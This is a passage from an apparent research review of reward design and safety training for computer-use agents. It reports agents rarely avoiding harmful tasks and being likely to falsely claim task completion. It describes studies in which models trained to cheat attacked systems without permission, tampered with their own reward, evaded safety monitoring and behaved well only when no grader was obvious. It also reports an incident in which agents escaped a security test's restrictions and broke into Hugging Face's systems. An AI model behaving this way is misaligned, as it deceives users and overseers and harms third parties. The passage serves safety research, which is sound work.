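Learning to complete more tasks hardly changed how often the agent avoided harm. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Plus, solved 73.3% of OSWorld but also avoided only 5% of the attacks. Most of the improvement came from the 81 refusals. The 66% figure on OS-BLIND counts every attempt in which the harm didn't happen, including those where the agent failed, so it overstates how often the agent recognised a danger.

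The agent trained only on successful trajectories learned by imitation, so the experiment does not show how reinforcement learning for task success would affect an agent with no safety training. When Kang and colleagues applied that kind of reinforcement learning to the agent trained on both kinds of safety demonstration, its avoidance rate fell by only two points.

For tasks with a hazard, the researchers define success as

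r = task score × [no forbidden event at any step]

An agent that triggers the hazard earns nothing, even if it completes the task. The program that looks for forbidden events checks after every action, because a check of only the final state would miss an agent that triggered the hazard and then restored the screen to normal.

The agent is also likely to learn to report completion falsely. If a judge gives more reward to failed attempts that end with a claim of success, the reward equation predicts that the agent will make the claim more often, whether or not it is true. The agent would then mislead its user as well as the judge. None of the GUI experiments above measured this effect.

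### Wider misbehaviour

Language models that learn to cheat in training may also misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) told a model how to cheat in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train a released model, then trained it in those environments. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the cheating generalised into broader misalignment.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) followed this up at a larger scale by training a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 real training environments where they knew an agent could cheat. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked systems without permission to get a better score. The version from before this training never did this. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. It behaved normally in tests without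 an obvious grader, which would make the problem easy to miss.

Three researchers, including MacDiarmid, worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. The team also chose the environments because they were easy to cheat in, so a normal training run should contain less cheating. The studies are a reason to take false positives seriously in GUI training, but neither was about GUI agents, so they are not evidence that a lenient screenshot judge would have the same effect.

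OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an unplanned case from July 2026, in which several of the company's models escaped the restrictions on a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced them. The company says this may have contributed to the incident. These agents worked through code and networks, not a graphical interface.

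Tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved before contributed heavily to the incident. There were 198 of them among the test's 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. They made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board during the incident. OpenAI reports that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that some tried increasingly risky approaches as they worked longer.

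The incident happened during testing, but training an agent on tasks it always fails could create similar pressure. Removing impossible tasks would help, and so would letting the agent stop and report that it could not finish. But if such reports earn a reward, an agent that never succeeds could collect it by giving up at the first step.
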